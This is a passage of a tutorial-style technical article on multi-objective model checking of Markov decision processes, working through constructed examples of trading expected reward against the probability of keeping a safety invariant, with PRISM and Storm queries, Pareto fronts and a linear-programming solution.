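# Trading expected reward against the probability of keeping a safety invariant: multi-objective model checking of Markov decision processes

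## The model, the reward and the invariant

Multi-objective model checking is a method for working out what an agent can achieve under uncertainty when two or more goals compete. A designer writes down a probabilistic model of the agent and its surroundings, a reward for doing the task, and a condition that must always hold. A program then computes which pairs of average reward and probability of never breaking the condition are possible. The pairs of most interest form the Pareto front, where neither value can rise unless the other falls.

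The method grew out of model checking, a formal verification technique in which a program exhaustively searches a model of a system and reports whether a precisely stated property holds. Probabilistic model checking does the same for models that include chance, and its results are often numbers, such as the highest probability that a message arrives. PRISM and Storm are two programs of this kind. They use exhaustive search and numerical solution rather than a sample of simulated runs, so a result about every strategy covers every strategy in the model. Whether the result carries over to the real system depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are, and Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that these are often approximations from data.

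### States, actions and strategies

The models here are Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and at least one available action in every state. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the next state is then drawn from a probability distribution that depends only on the current state and that action. In verification, the choice of action can also represent something that no designer controls. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention unknown environments and the order in which parallel processes take their turns in their tutorial *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. In what follows, the agent makes the choices.

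Take a digging machine with two states, intact and broken. The example is constructed, numbers included. The machine starts intact.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | dig | 2 | intact with probability 0.9, broken with probability 0.1 |
| intact | rest | 0 | intact |
| broken | wait | 0 | broken |

A strategy, also called a policy, scheduler or adversary, is a rule that picks the next action. Formally, it is a function from finite histories to probability distributions over the actions available in the last state, so its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far and may be random. A strategy is randomized if it sometimes chooses at random, and deterministic otherwise. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state.

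These two distinctions are independent, and the digging machine has a strategy for each combination. "Always dig" is deterministic and memoryless. "Dig twice, then rest for ever" is deterministic but has to count the digs, because the machine is in the same state before the first dig, between the digs and after the second. "Toss a fair coin before every step and dig on heads" is randomized and memoryless. A fourth strategy tosses the coin once, at the start, and repeats the first action for as long as the machine is intact. It is randomized and has to store the result of the toss, for which one bit of memory is enough. A finite-memory strategy has a finite set of modes and a rule for moving between them, and a memoryless strategy is one with a single mode.

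A run is one complete history of the system, an infinite sequence of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. The MDP alone does not assign probabilities to runs. For example, the probability that the machine breaks depends on how often it digs, which the MDP does not specify. A strategy settles all of the agent's choices and so turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process driven only by chance.

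The probability of a finite beginning of a run is then the product of the strategy's and the model's probabilities along it. Under "dig twice, then rest" the machine breaks at the first dig with probability 0.1, survives the first and breaks at the second with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and survives both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The set of all infinite runs that share a beginning has the probability of that beginning. These probabilities extend in exactly one way to every set of runs that matters here, such as the set of all runs in which the machine eventually breaks. We use sets because a single infinite run often has probability 0. For example, under "always dig" there is one run in which the machine never breaks, and its probability is the limit of 0.9ⁿ as n grows, which is 0.

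### Reward summed along the run

Each time the agent takes an action, it collects the reward attached to that action. Models can also attach rewards to states, but the multi-objective part of PRISM supports only transition rewards. The total reward of a run is the sum of the rewards collected along it, and the expected total reward is the average of this total over all runs, weighted by their probabilities under the strategy.

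Under "dig twice, then rest", the machine earns 2 for the first dig and another 2 with probability 0.9, so the expected total is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. Under "always dig", the sum has infinitely many terms, but it can be found by solving one equation. Let x be the expected total from the intact state. The machine earns 2 immediately and is intact again with probability 0.9, in which case the expected total from there is again x. So x = 2 + 0.9x, which gives x = 20.

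The definition allows the total reward to be infinite. In an ordinary model, the total along an infinite run is finite only if the run eventually stays forever in a part of the model where the reward is 0. The digging machine meets this requirement because resting and waiting both have reward 0, and a machine that keeps digging eventually breaks down.

A common way to avoid infinite totals is discounting, which multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ for some fixed γ below 1. The sum is then always finite, but later reward counts for less. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues object in *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2011) that discounting does not accurately capture a large class of practical quantities, such as the expected total time an algorithm takes to finish. Expected total reward counts a second at the end of a computation the same as a second at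 the start, but it requires checking that the totals are finite.

### The invariant belongs to the whole run

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state of a run. Temporal logic, the notation in which model checkers take statements about time, writes it G safe, with G for "globally". The opposite statement is F unsafe: at some point the run reaches an unsafe state. For any given run exactly one of the two is true, so under every strategy

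Pr(G safe) = 1 − Pr(F unsafe).

The left-hand side is the safety probability of the strategy. Because of this identity, a program that can compute the probability of reaching a set of states can also compute the probability of keeping an invariant. The highest safety probability that any strategy achieves is 1 minus the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state. The safety probability guaranteed under every strategy is 1 minus the highest probability of reaching one.

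Invariants are the simplest safety objectives. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) defines a safety objective by its bad prefixes, which are finite beginnings of a run that violate the objective whatever follows. A run meets the objective if it has no bad prefix. The paper also covers conditions on the order of events, which a small automaton can track alongside the MDP, and the computation again reduces to reaching a set of states. An invariant needs no automaton, because a prefix is bad as soon as it contains an unsafe state. A violation therefore always appears after finitely many steps, but a safe prefix does not prove that the invariant will hold forever.

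One model in the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues helps show how permanent a violation is. A system has to complete a task. A safe procedure completes it with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start. A risky procedure completes it with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails completely, after which the system needs a reset to start again. One strategy picks the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on the first attempt and uses the safe one on all later attempts, after a reset if the risky procedure failed. Under this strategy, the system eventually completes the task with probability 1.

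We add to the tutorial's example the invariant that the system is never in the failed state. The first attempt breaks this invariant with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and later attempts cannot break it, so the safety probability is 0.8. A run that fails, resets and then succeeds still violates the invariant, because the reset repairs the system but does not remove the failed state from the run.

For the same reason, a limit on the risk of each step is a different requirement from a limit on the risk of the whole run. If a single dig broke the machine with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, the machine would survive a thousand digs in a row with probability of only about 0.37, and endless digging would still give a safety probability of 0. The invariant applies forever unless it has a time bound. The designer can add one when the system has a known working life, and PRISM has a form of G that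 covers only the first t steps.

Under any strategy, a run of the MDP eventually settles in an end component with probability 1. An end component is a set of states and actions such that none of the actions can lead out of the set and an agent can get from each state in the set to every other using only those actions. The agent can therefore stay in the set forever and visit every state in it. The digging machine has two end components, the intact state with the action rest and the broken state with the action wait. The intact state with the action dig is not one, because each dig may lead out of it. An agent can keep an invariant forever with positive probability only if it can reach, through safe states, an end component whose states are all safe. The expected total reward is bounded over all strategies exactly when no reachable end component contains a rewarded action.

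### Two best values, two strategies

With a single objective, the best strategy is the one with the highest value. Here each strategy has two values, its expected reward and its probability of keeping the invariant. The values for the digging machine's strategies are as follows.

| Strategy | Expected total reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| always dig | 20 | 0 |
| always rest | 0 | 1 |
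| dig twice, then rest | 3.8 | 0.81 |
| toss a coin before every step | 20 | 0 |
| toss once, repeat the first action | 10 | 0.5 |

In the fourth row, the machine digs half the time and still breaks with probability 1. Resting between digs only delays the breakdown, and the machine makes ten digs on average before it breaks, just as it would if it always dug.

There is no ranking of these rows without a further decision about how much reward is worth how much safety. Nor does it help to compute the two best values separately. A check for reward alone returns 20 and a check for safety alone returns 1, and both are correct, but they belong to different strategies. Suppose the designer wants an expected reward of at least 10 and a safety probability of at least 0.6. Each requirement passes on its own. Together they are impossible, and for this model the proof takes two lines. The machine can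 break only once, and each dig breaks it with probability 0.1, so the probability that it ever breaks is 0.1 times the expected number of digs. The expected reward is 2 times the same number. Hence under every strategy

expected total reward = 20 × (1 − safety probability),

and a reward of 10 leaves a safety probability of exactly 0.5.

The difficulty also arises without rewards. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, open with an MDP in which the agent chooses once among three actions and wants to reach two targets. The first action reaches target one with probability 0.6 and never reaches target two. The second reaches target two with probability 0.8 and never reaches target one. The third reaches each with probability 0.5. Checking the targets separately would return 0.6 and 0.8, but no strategy comes near that pair,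 because the two probabilities add up to at most 1 under every action and therefore under any random mixture of them. The third action may well be the one a designer would want, but neither check would find it because it is best for neither target. In engineering models the conflict is often between resources. Hensel and colleagues describe one strategy that is optimal for time and another that is optimal for energy, each of which may waste the other resource. Quatmann (2023), in *Verification of multi-objective Markov models*, gives the failure probability and the expected time to completion as two objectives that can conflict.

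If both requirements must hold under all strategies, it is enough to verify each separately, as Forejt and colleagues note in their 2011 paper. Separate checks are not enough when the designer wants a single strategy that meets both, since one strategy may meet the first requirement and another the second while none meets both. PRISM has different notation for the two cases. An ordinary bound, such as an error probability below 0.01, applies to all strategies of an MDP, whereas bounds inside the "multi" operator hold if a single strategy meets all of them at once.

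Operations researchers studied this problem as constrained MDPs well before the verification community did. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) covers controllers that minimize one cost subject to limits on the others. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger studied multiple discounted rewards in 2006, and Etessami and colleagues studied the probabilities of temporal-logic conditions in the 2007 conference version of their paper. In 2011, Forejt and colleagues combined such conditions with expected total reward, and their implementation became one of PRISM's solution methods. Storm, open-source since 2017, also supports multi-objective checking. A designer can use PRISM to check whether some strategy meets all the thresholds, to optimize one value while the others stay within their thresholds, or to compute the whole Pareto front.

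## A courier with five routes: the three queries and how to read the Pareto front

A courier has one parcel to deliver and can take any of five routes. The invariant is that the courier never has a collision. Each route has a fixed fee, which the courier receives on setting out, and a known probability of arriving without a collision. The example and its numbers are made up.

| Route | Expected reward | Safety probability |
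|---|---|---|
| safe | 4 | 1 |
| detour | 5 | 0.95 |
| middle | 7 | 0.9 |
| fast | 10 | 0.5 |
| careless | 10 | 0.1 |

The courier chooses only once, so a strategy just assigns a probability to each route. Both values are averages over runs, so a random choice gives the average of the routes' values, weighted by those probabilities. For example, taking safe and fast equally often gives an expected reward of 7 and a safety probability of 0.75. If we plot reward horizontally and safety probability vertically, the mixtures of two routes form the straight line between them. The mixtures of all five fill a four-sided shape with corners at safe, middle, fast and careless, and detour lies inside it.

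One pair of values dominates another if it is at least as good in both parts and better in at least one. Fast dominates careless because it has the same expected reward and is safer. No single route dominates detour, since safe has a lower expected reward and middle is less safe. But a courier who takes safe half the time and middle the other half has an expected reward of 5.5 at a safety probability of 0.95, which beats detour's 5 at the same safety. So neither careless nor detour is on the front. Middle is on the front because it lies well above the line from safe to fast, where a reward of 7 comes with a safety probability of only 0.75.

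The front therefore consists of two line segments, one from safe to middle and one from middle to fast. We can prove that no strategy lies above the first segment by computing reward + 30 × safety probability for each route, which gives 34 for safe, 33.5 for detour, 34 for middle, 25 for fast and 13 for careless. A mixture of routes gives a weighted average of these numbers, so no strategy gets more than 34, and the strategies on the segment get exactly 34. The same argument works for the second segment with reward + 7.5 × safety probability, which is 13.75 for middle and fast and less for the other three routes.

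### The three queries in PRISM and Storm

The courier fits into a short PRISM model:

```
mdp

module courier
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 = at the depot, 1 = arrived, 2 = collided

  [safe]      s=0 -> (s'=1);
  [detour]    s=0 -> 0.95:(s'=1) + 0.05:(s'=2);
  [middle]    s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [fast]      s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=2);
  [careless]  s=0 -> 0.1:(s'=1) + 0.9:(s'=2);
  [stop]      s>0 -> true;
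endmodule

label "nocrash" = s<2;
label "done" = s>0;

rewards "fee"
  [safe]      true : 4;
  [detour]    true : 5;
  [middle]    true : 7;
  [fast]      true : 10;
  [careless]  true : 10;
endrewards
```

The label `nocrash` marks the safe states, so the invariant is `G "nocrash"`. After the trip, the action `stop` repeats forever with reward 0. In a query, `R{"fee"}` with `[ C ]` means the expected total reward, and `P` with `[ G "nocrash" ]` means the probability that the invariant holds.

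For an **achievability query**, the designer gives a threshold for every objective, and the program determines whether some strategy meets them all. Suppose the designer wants an expected reward of at least 6 and a safety probability of at least 0.95:

```
multi(R{"fee"}>=6 [ C ], P>=0.95 [ G "nocrash" ])
```

The answer is false. Meeting both thresholds would require a weighted sum of at least 6 + 30 × 0.95 = 34.5, and no strategy gets more than 34. If the designer lowers the reward threshold to 5.5, the answer becomes true.

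The thresholds are lower bounds. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) gives the usual definition, under which a pair is achievable if some strategy attains at least the pair's value in every component. The pair (2, 0.3) is achievable for the courier because the safe route exceeds both numbers, even though every route's expected reward is above 2.

An answer of false does not show how far the thresholds are out of reach. For that, the designer can use a **numerical query**, which leaves one objective open and keeps thresholds on the others:

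```
multi(R{"fee"}max=? [ C ], P>=0.95 [ G "nocrash" ])
```

The answer is 5.5. By hand, the limit of 34 leaves at most 34 − 30 × 0.95 = 5.5 for the reward, and the courier reaches this by tossing a fair coin between safe and middle. The designer can also fix the reward and leave the safety probability open:

```
multi(Pmax=? [ G "nocrash" ], R{"fee"}>=6 [ C ])
```

This gives (34 − 6) / 30, or about 0.933. From the two numerical queries, the designer learns that the safety threshold of 0.95 can be kept by accepting a reward of 5.5 instead of 6, or the reward of 6 can be kept by accepting a safety probability of about 0.933.

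Forejt and colleagues define the answer to a numerical query in their 2011 paper as a supremum, the smallest number that no strategy exceeds. In general, strategies can approach a supremum without reaching it, but *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* notes that in finite-state models like this one, some strategy achieves each Pareto optimal point exactly. If no strategy meets the thresholds, a numerical query has no value to return. For instance, no route gives a reward of 12, so there is no highest safety probability among strategies with a reward of at least 12.

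*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) applies a numerical query to a children's board game. The players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives, and their only real decision is which fruit to take when the die shows a basket. The best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. If winning does not matter, the players can make the game last at most 22.34 rounds on average. The numerical query maximizes the expected number of rounds among strategies that win with probability at least 0.6. The result is lower than 22.34, so the strategy that makes the game longest wins less than 60% of the time.

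A **Pareto query** leaves both objectives open:

```
multi(R{"fee"}max=? [ C ], Pmax=? [ G "nocrash" ])
```

The answer consists of the three vertices (4, 1), (7, 0.9) and (10, 0.5), which are enough to describe the front even though it has infinitely many points. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) states that, for reachability objectives, the extreme points of a front give a finite representation of it, and all its other points are mixtures of them.

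The designer can answer the other queries from the front without running the program again, as Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker point out in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012). The point (6, 0.95) is achievable unless it lies above the front. The highest reward at a safety probability of 0.95 is where a horizontal line at 0.95 meets the front. However, Pareto queries can take a lot of computation, and *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) describes them as practical only for a very small number of objectives. They are usually practical with two objectives, as here.

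PRISM's default solution method, value iteration, handles all three queries. The alternative, linear programming, does not support Pareto queries, according to PRISM's *Multi-objective properties*. PRISM also computes values for only a single initial state, so a designer comparing two depots has to run the query once for each.

Storm uses the same `multi(...)` notation and distinguishes the three queries in the same way, by how many objectives have no threshold: none, one, or several. According to Storm's *Properties* page, if no strategy meets the thresholds in a numerical query, as with the reward of 12, Storm returns False instead of a number. For the reward, the page lists an operator also used in ordinary PRISM queries, `R{"fee"}max=? [ F "done" ]`, which gives the maximum expected reward until the run reaches a state labelled `done`. In the courier model, this equals the total reward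 because the fee comes with the first action and no reward follows. In a model where reward continues after the target, the two operators give different numbers.

None of the three queries can express every requirement on a pair of values, because the thresholds are constants. Suppose the courier's routes cross two districts and the city wants the collision probability to be the same in both. According to *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026), no multi-objective achievability query can express this kind of requirement, in which two sets of states must be reached with equal probability.

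### Vertices, edges and exchange rates

The front gives the highest reward for each safety probability that a designer might require.

| Required safety probability | Highest expected reward | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | fast |
| 0.7 | 8.5 | half middle, half fast |
| 0.9 | 7 | middle |
| 0.95 | 5.5 | half safe, half middle |
| 0.99 | 4.3 | nine tenths safe, one tenth middle |
| 1 | 4 | safe |

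Each vertex (corner) of the front has a deterministic strategy that attains it. Here the vertices are the routes safe, middle and fast. An edge is the line segment between two neighbouring vertices. The points inside an edge come from mixing the strategies at its ends, so a designer who picks one of these points must accept a courier who sometimes chooses at random. Without randomization, the best choice at a required safety probability of 0.95 is detour, with a reward of 5.

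The slope of an edge is an exchange rate between reward and safety. From safe to middle, the reward rises by 3 and the safety probability falls by 0.1, so the rate is 3 / 0.1 = 30 units of reward per unit of probability. From middle to fast, the reward again rises by 3 but the safety probability falls by 0.4, so the rate is 7.5. Equivalently, each percentage point of safety gained reduces the reward by 0.075 units between fast and middle, and by 0.3 between middle and safe.

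The front bends at the middle route, where the reward given up per percentage point of safety quadruples. A designer who starts from fast can give up 3 units of reward to cut the collision probability from 0.5 to 0.1, but giving up another 3 units removes only the last 0.1. Bends are therefore good places to look for a compromise. Whether middle is the right compromise depends on how much reward the designer is willing to give up for safety, which the front doesn't show. Someone willing to give up 0.2 units per percentage point should stop at middle, because moving from fast to middle requires 0.075 units per point and moving from middle to safe requires 0.3. Someone willing to give up 0.5 should choose safe.

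The Pareto front always bulges outwards, so the expected reward lost per percentage point of safety rises from each edge to the next as safety increases. If this rate fell at some vertex, the straight line between the two neighbouring vertices would pass above that vertex, and a mixture of the neighbours would dominate it.

Each end point of the front maximises one objective and breaks ties in favour of the other. At the safety end, the safety probability is 1 and the reward is 4, the most that any perfectly safe strategy earns. At the reward end, the reward is 10 and the safety probability is 0.5, the highest that any strategy with this reward achieves. In many other models every strategy carries some risk, so the highest safety probability on the front is below 1.

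No strategy can reach a point above the Pareto front. The computation covers every strategy, including those that use memory or randomization, so more planning won't give the courier a reward of 6 with a safety probability of 0.95. Reaching that point requires changing the system, for example by opening a new route or making an existing one safer, and then updating the model. If the middle route's safety probability rose from 0.9 to 0.95, the courier could take it for a reward of 7, which is more than the designer's required 6. If the route's true safety probability is actually 0.8, not the modeled 0.9, the real front lies below the computed one.

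Parker (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, runs all three queries on a robot moving through a six-square grid. The invariant is that the robot never enters the hazard square. The other objective is the probability that the robot visits a goal infinitely often. Thresholds of 0.7 for the invariant and 0.2 for the goal are achievable together, and the highest goal probability with a safety probability of at least 0.7 is about 0.2278.

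Parker's front is a single edge. According to the probabilities in his diagram, the robot at one end heads east from the start, enters the hazard with certainty and reaches the goal with probability 0.5. At the other end, it heads south, avoids the hazard with probability 0.9 and reaches the goal with probability 0.15. Along the whole edge, the goal probability falls by 0.35 / 0.9, or about 0.39, per unit of safety probability gained, so there is no bend to suggest a compromise. His plot has safety on the horizontal axis, so a steep edge means that a small gain in safety requires a large loss in goal probability. In a plot of the courier with safety on the vertical axis, a steep edge means that a large gain in safety requires only a small loss in reward.

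PRISM's raw output is slightly harder to read than a plot. In the user-forum thread *Multi-Objective Adversary Generation Mismatch*, Amy Fang (2020) posted the result of a Pareto query that maximizes the probability of an invariant and minimizes the expected total of a reward called `numAgents`. PRISM returned eight points in no particular order. Dave Parker, who maintains PRISM, explained that the program searches with different weightings of the objectives and finds corner points along the way. The table below lists the eight points, rounded and sorted by probability, with a last column calculated from Fang's figures.

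| Safety probability | Expected `numAgents` | Cost of each further percentage point since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 0.304 | 4.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.346 | 4.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.482 | 7.42 | 0.19 |
| 0.510 | 7.97 | 0.20 |
| 0.535 | 8.53 | 0.23 |
| 0.625 | 10.64 | 0.23 |
| 0.634 | 11.75 | 1.24 |

The expected total rises steadily with the safety probability at first, then jumps. Going from 0.625 to 0.634 adds less than one percentage point of safety but increases the expected total by about 10%. A single query for the highest safety probability would have returned 0.634 without showing that 0.625 was available at a lower expected total.

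### What the safety probability leaves out

The safety probability is the expected fraction of runs without a collision. If the courier makes 1,000 separate trips with a safety probability of 0.95, about 50 of them will include a collision. The probability does not depend on how bad those collisions are, because one that scratches a bumper breaks the invariant just as a fatal one does. In a longer model, a run with ten collisions would also count the same as a run with one.

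This matters whenever strategies differ in the kind of violation they risk. Suppose we add to the example that half of the collisions on the middle route injure someone, but only one in twenty on the fast route, where traffic is heavy and collisions are mostly scrapes. The probability that a trip injures someone is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on the middle route and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 on the fast route. The fast route has five times as many collisions but half as many injuries. A designer who looked only at the Pareto front for collisions would think that moving from the fast route to the middle one makes the courier safer, but it would double the probability of injury, which most people care about more.

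The designer can fix this by including severity in the model. One way is to split the collided state in two, one with an injury and one without, and add a second invariant that nobody is ever injured. PRISM accepts more than two objectives in a query, so the query can include a threshold such as `P>=0.97 [ G "noinjury" ]` as well as the one for collisions. The fast route would meet this threshold and the middle route would not. Another option is to add up the expected damage as a second reward. However, in the 2012 method of Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, thresholds on rewards without a time limit must either all be lower bounds or all be upper bounds, so a query could not require a fee of at least 7 and damage of at most 1. A time limit on the rewards avoids this problem and changes nothing for a courier who makes one trip.

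### Unavoidable risk and permitted risk

The front shows that 0.5 is the highest probability of avoiding a collision at an expected reward of 10. The fast route achieves this, but the careless route has the same expected reward and avoids a collision with probability only 0.1.

A Pareto query returns the same three vertices with or without the careless route in the model, because the front shows only the best available combinations of reward and safety, and careless is never part of one. The front therefore gives the lowest possible risk at a given reward. For example, any courier who earns 10 has a collision with probability at least 0.5. The front does not give the highest risk a courier could take while still meeting a reward requirement.

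To find the permitted risk, the designer keeps the threshold on the reward and minimizes the safety probability:

```
multi(Pmin=? [ G "nocrash" ], R{"fee"}>=10 [ C ])
```

Only the fast and careless routes earn a reward of 10, so any strategy that meets the threshold is a mixture of the two, and the lowest safety probability among these mixtures is 0.1. The risk of a collision at a reward of 10 therefore ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. The front can answer every query that maximizes both values, but it cannot answer this one because it does not include the careless route. In practice, a threshold of 9.99 is a little more reliable than 10, because the highest possible reward is exactly 10 and a small rounding error might make that threshold look unreachable. The answer is still 0.1 with the lower threshold.

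Lowering the reward threshold does not reduce the permitted risk. If the designer asks for a reward of at least 7, or at least 4, the careless route still qualifies and the minimum is still 0.1. In this model, no requirement on reward alone guarantees more protection than the worst route provides.

The distinction matters most when one person computes the front and someone else chooses the strategy. Suppose a manager reads that a reward of 10 comes with a safety probability of 0.5, decides that this is acceptable and tells the courier to maximize the fee. The courier can follow that instruction by taking the careless route. The same can happen in PRISM. PRISM's *Strategies* explains that the program can generate an optimal strategy along with the best value. For the ordinary query `R{"fee"}max=? [ F "done" ]`, both fast and careless are optimal, and nothing in the query favors fast.

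The designer can close the gap either by requiring whoever chooses the strategy to meet both values or by handing over the strategy that attains the chosen point on the front. The second way relies on the export being correct. Fang started her thread because some of the strategies PRISM exported did not match the points in its output. Parker replied that the points seemed correct and that the fault was in the export, which is hard to get right when one objective is maximized and the other minimized. He fixed the export. A designer can check an exported strategy by applying it to the model, which gives a Markov chain, and computing both values again on that chain.

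### Claims about every strategy

Since an ordinary `P` bound covers all strategies and `multi(...)` asks for only one, the two can give opposite answers for the same number:

```
P>=0.5 [ G "nocrash" ]
multi(P>=0.5 [ G "nocrash" ], R{"fee"}>=10 [ C ])
```

The ordinary bound is false because the careless route has a safety probability of 0.1. The multi-objective query is true, even though it adds a requirement, because the fast route meets both thresholds.

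According to Storm's documentation, the program checks an ordinary bound with `>` or `>=` by computing the lowest probability under any strategy, and one with `<` or `<=` by computing the highest. If the least favourable strategy satisfies the bound, all the others do too. The courier's lowest safety probability is 0.1, so `P>=0.1` would be true and any stricter lower bound would be false.

Ordinary bounds are enough for a claim such as "every strategy has a safety probability of at least 0.1", but not for a conditional claim such as "every strategy with a reward of at least 10 has a safety probability of at least 0.5", because the condition selects strategies by the other objective. Forejt and colleagues (2011) call such claims verification queries and show how to reduce them to achievability queries. A claim about every strategy is true exactly when it has no counterexample, so the designer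 negates the claim and searches for a strategy that satisfies the negation.

In this case, a counterexample would be a strategy with a reward of at least 10 and a safety probability below 0.5:

```
multi(R{"fee"}>=10 [ C ], P<0.5 [ G "nocrash" ])
```

The answer is true, with careless as the counterexample, so the claim is false. To test whether every strategy with a reward of at least 10 has a safety probability of at least 0.1, the designer would replace 0.5 with 0.1 in the query. The answer would then be false, because no strategy has a safety probability below 0.1, and so this second claim is true.

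In general, for two conditions A and B on a strategy's values,

every strategy that meets A also meets B ⇔ no strategy meets A and violates B.

We can also read a claim about every strategy from the front, but only as an upper limit: no strategy combines a reward of 10 with a safety probability above 0.5. The false claim from above, that every strategy with a reward of 10 has a safety probability of at least 0.5, turns this upper limit into a lower one. The upper limit tells us how much risk is unavoidable at that reward, but we would need a lower limit to know how much risk is permitted.

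The reduction also covers claims with several conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". Forejt and colleagues rewrite the negated claim as a list of alternatives, each of which is a set of thresholds that one strategy would have to meet together. The designer needs one achievability query for each alternative, and the claim is true if every answer is false. For example, take the claim that every courier who earns at least 7 has a safety probability between 0.5 and 0.9. A counterexample earns at least 7 and is either below 0.5 or above 0.9, which makes two queries:

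```
multi(R{"fee"}>=7 [ C ], P<0.5 [ G "nocrash" ])
multi(R{"fee"}>=7 [ C ], P>0.9 [ G "nocrash" ])
```

The query for a safety probability below 0.5 is true because the careless route satisfies it, so the claim fails. The query for a safety probability above 0.9 is false because the middle route is the safest way to earn 7, and its safety probability is at most 0.9.

Forejt and colleagues developed the reduction partly for systems that are too large to check in one piece. They split such a system into components and prove that one component meets a guarantee whenever the rest of the system meets an assumption. In one example, they assume that a controller requests at most 0.5 slow jobs on average, and guarantee that a machine's expected running time is then at most 19/6 time units. To prove this, they check that no strategy of the machine has both an average of at most 0.5 slow jobs and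 an expected running time above 19/6.

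## A machine with two jobs: solving a query by linear programming and why the optimum is randomized

The machine in that last proof has two jobs, done one after the other, and can do each fast or slow. Forejt and colleagues use it as their running example, and it is small enough that we can solve a numerical query about it by hand. A fast attempt takes 1 unit of time, uses 20 units of energy, and fails with probability 0.1, after which the machine must retry the job. A slow attempt takes 3 units of time, uses 10 units of energy, and never fails.

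| State | Action | Time | Energy | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first job | fast | 1 | 20 | second job with probability 0.9, first job with probability 0.1 |
| first job | slow | 3 | 10 | second job |
| second job | fast | 1 | 20 | finished with probability 0.9, second job with probability 0.1 |
| second job | slow | 3 | 10 | finished |

Suppose the expected energy must not exceed 30. How quickly can the machine finish both jobs on average? In PRISM's notation, the query is:

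```
multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], R{"energy"}<=30 [ C ], P>=1 [ F "finished" ])
```

The answer is 49/11, or about 4.45 units of time. Only randomized strategies achieve it. The best deterministic strategy within the energy threshold takes 6.

### The linear program

The machine has infinitely many strategies, because each choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Linear programming avoids searching through them one by one by describing a strategy with four numbers, the expected number of times the machine takes each action in each state. Let f1 and s1 be the expected numbers of fast and slow attempts at the first job, and f2 and s2 the same for the second job. Each type of attempt takes the same time and energy whenever it happens, so these four numbers determine the expected time and energy.

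Not every set of four numbers belongs to a strategy. The machine arrives at the first job once at the start and again after every failed fast attempt, which makes 1 + 0.1 f1 arrivals on average. It must leave as often as it arrives, and every attempt counts as leaving, so f1 + s1 = 1 + 0.1 f1. This condition is flow conservation, and there is one such equation for each state. Together with the energy threshold, the equations give a linear program, in which both the quantity to optimize and all the conditions are linear in the variables:

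```
minimize     f1 + 3 s1 + f2 + 3 s2
subject to   f1 + s1 = 1 + 0.1 f1                    (first job)
             f2 + s2 = 0.9 f1 + s1 + 0.1 f2          (second job)
             20 f1 + 10 s1 + 20 f2 + 10 s2 <= 30     (energy)
             f1, s1, f2, s2 >= 0
```

The flow equations simplify to 0.9 f1 + s1 = 1 and 0.9 f2 + s2 = 1, which just means that the machine completes each job once. If F = f1 + f2 is the expected number of fast attempts overall, the expected number of slow attempts is 2 − 0.9F. Substituting this gives

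expected time = 6 − 1.7F and expected energy = 20 + 11F.

Each fast attempt therefore saves 1.7 units of time on average and uses 11 extra units of energy. The threshold of 30 allows at most F = 10/11, and the expected time is then 6 − 17/11 = 49/11.

In one solution, all the fast attempts are at the first job, with f1 = 10/11, s1 = 2/11, f2 = 0 and s2 = 1. To turn a solution into a strategy, we divide the count for each action by the total for its state. So at every attempt at the first job, the machine chooses fast with probability (10/11) / (12/11) = 5/6 and slow with probability 1/6. It always does the second job slowly.

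We can check this strategy without the linear program. An attempt at the first job fails with probability 5/6 × 0.1 = 1/12, so the machine needs 12/11 attempts on average. Each attempt takes an average of 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 3 = 4/3 units of time and uses 5/6 × 20 + 1/6 × 10 = 55/3 units of energy. The first job therefore takes 12/11 × 4/3 = 16/11 units of time and uses 12/11 × 55/3 = 20 units of energy. The second job adds 3 units of time and 10 units of energy, which brings the expected totals to 49/11 and 30.

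The general program has a variable y(s,a) for each state s and action a:

```
minimize     Σ cost(s,a) · y(s,a)
subject to   Σ_a y(s,a) = init(s) + Σ_{s',a'} P(s | s',a') · y(s',a')   for every state s
             Σ reward_j(s,a) · y(s,a) >= r_j  (or <= r_j)               for every threshold j
             y(s,a) >= 0
```

Here init(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others, and P(s | s',a') is the probability of moving to s after taking a' in s'. An achievability query needs no objective because it is true whenever the conditions have a solution. Linear programs allow only ≥ and ≤, so Etessami and colleagues write a strict threshold such as "more than 0.5" as "at least 0.5 + z" and maximize z. The query is true if the largest z is above 0.

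The number of variables grows with the number of state-action pairs, and the solving time is polynomial in the size of the model. The largest linear program in the case studies of Forejt and colleagues had 424,846 variables. It came from a consensus protocol with about 65.6 million states, which they had split into components. The whole check took 1,697 seconds on a PC with 8 GB of memory.

### Turning an invariant into a row

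The program for the machine has no row for finishing the jobs because a machine that keeps working finishes both with probability 1. In the full model, however, a controller can switch the machine off, which takes no time or energy. Without a row requiring the jobs to be finished, the quickest strategy would be never to start, with an expected time of 0. The full model therefore needs that row, and an invariant needs its own row too.

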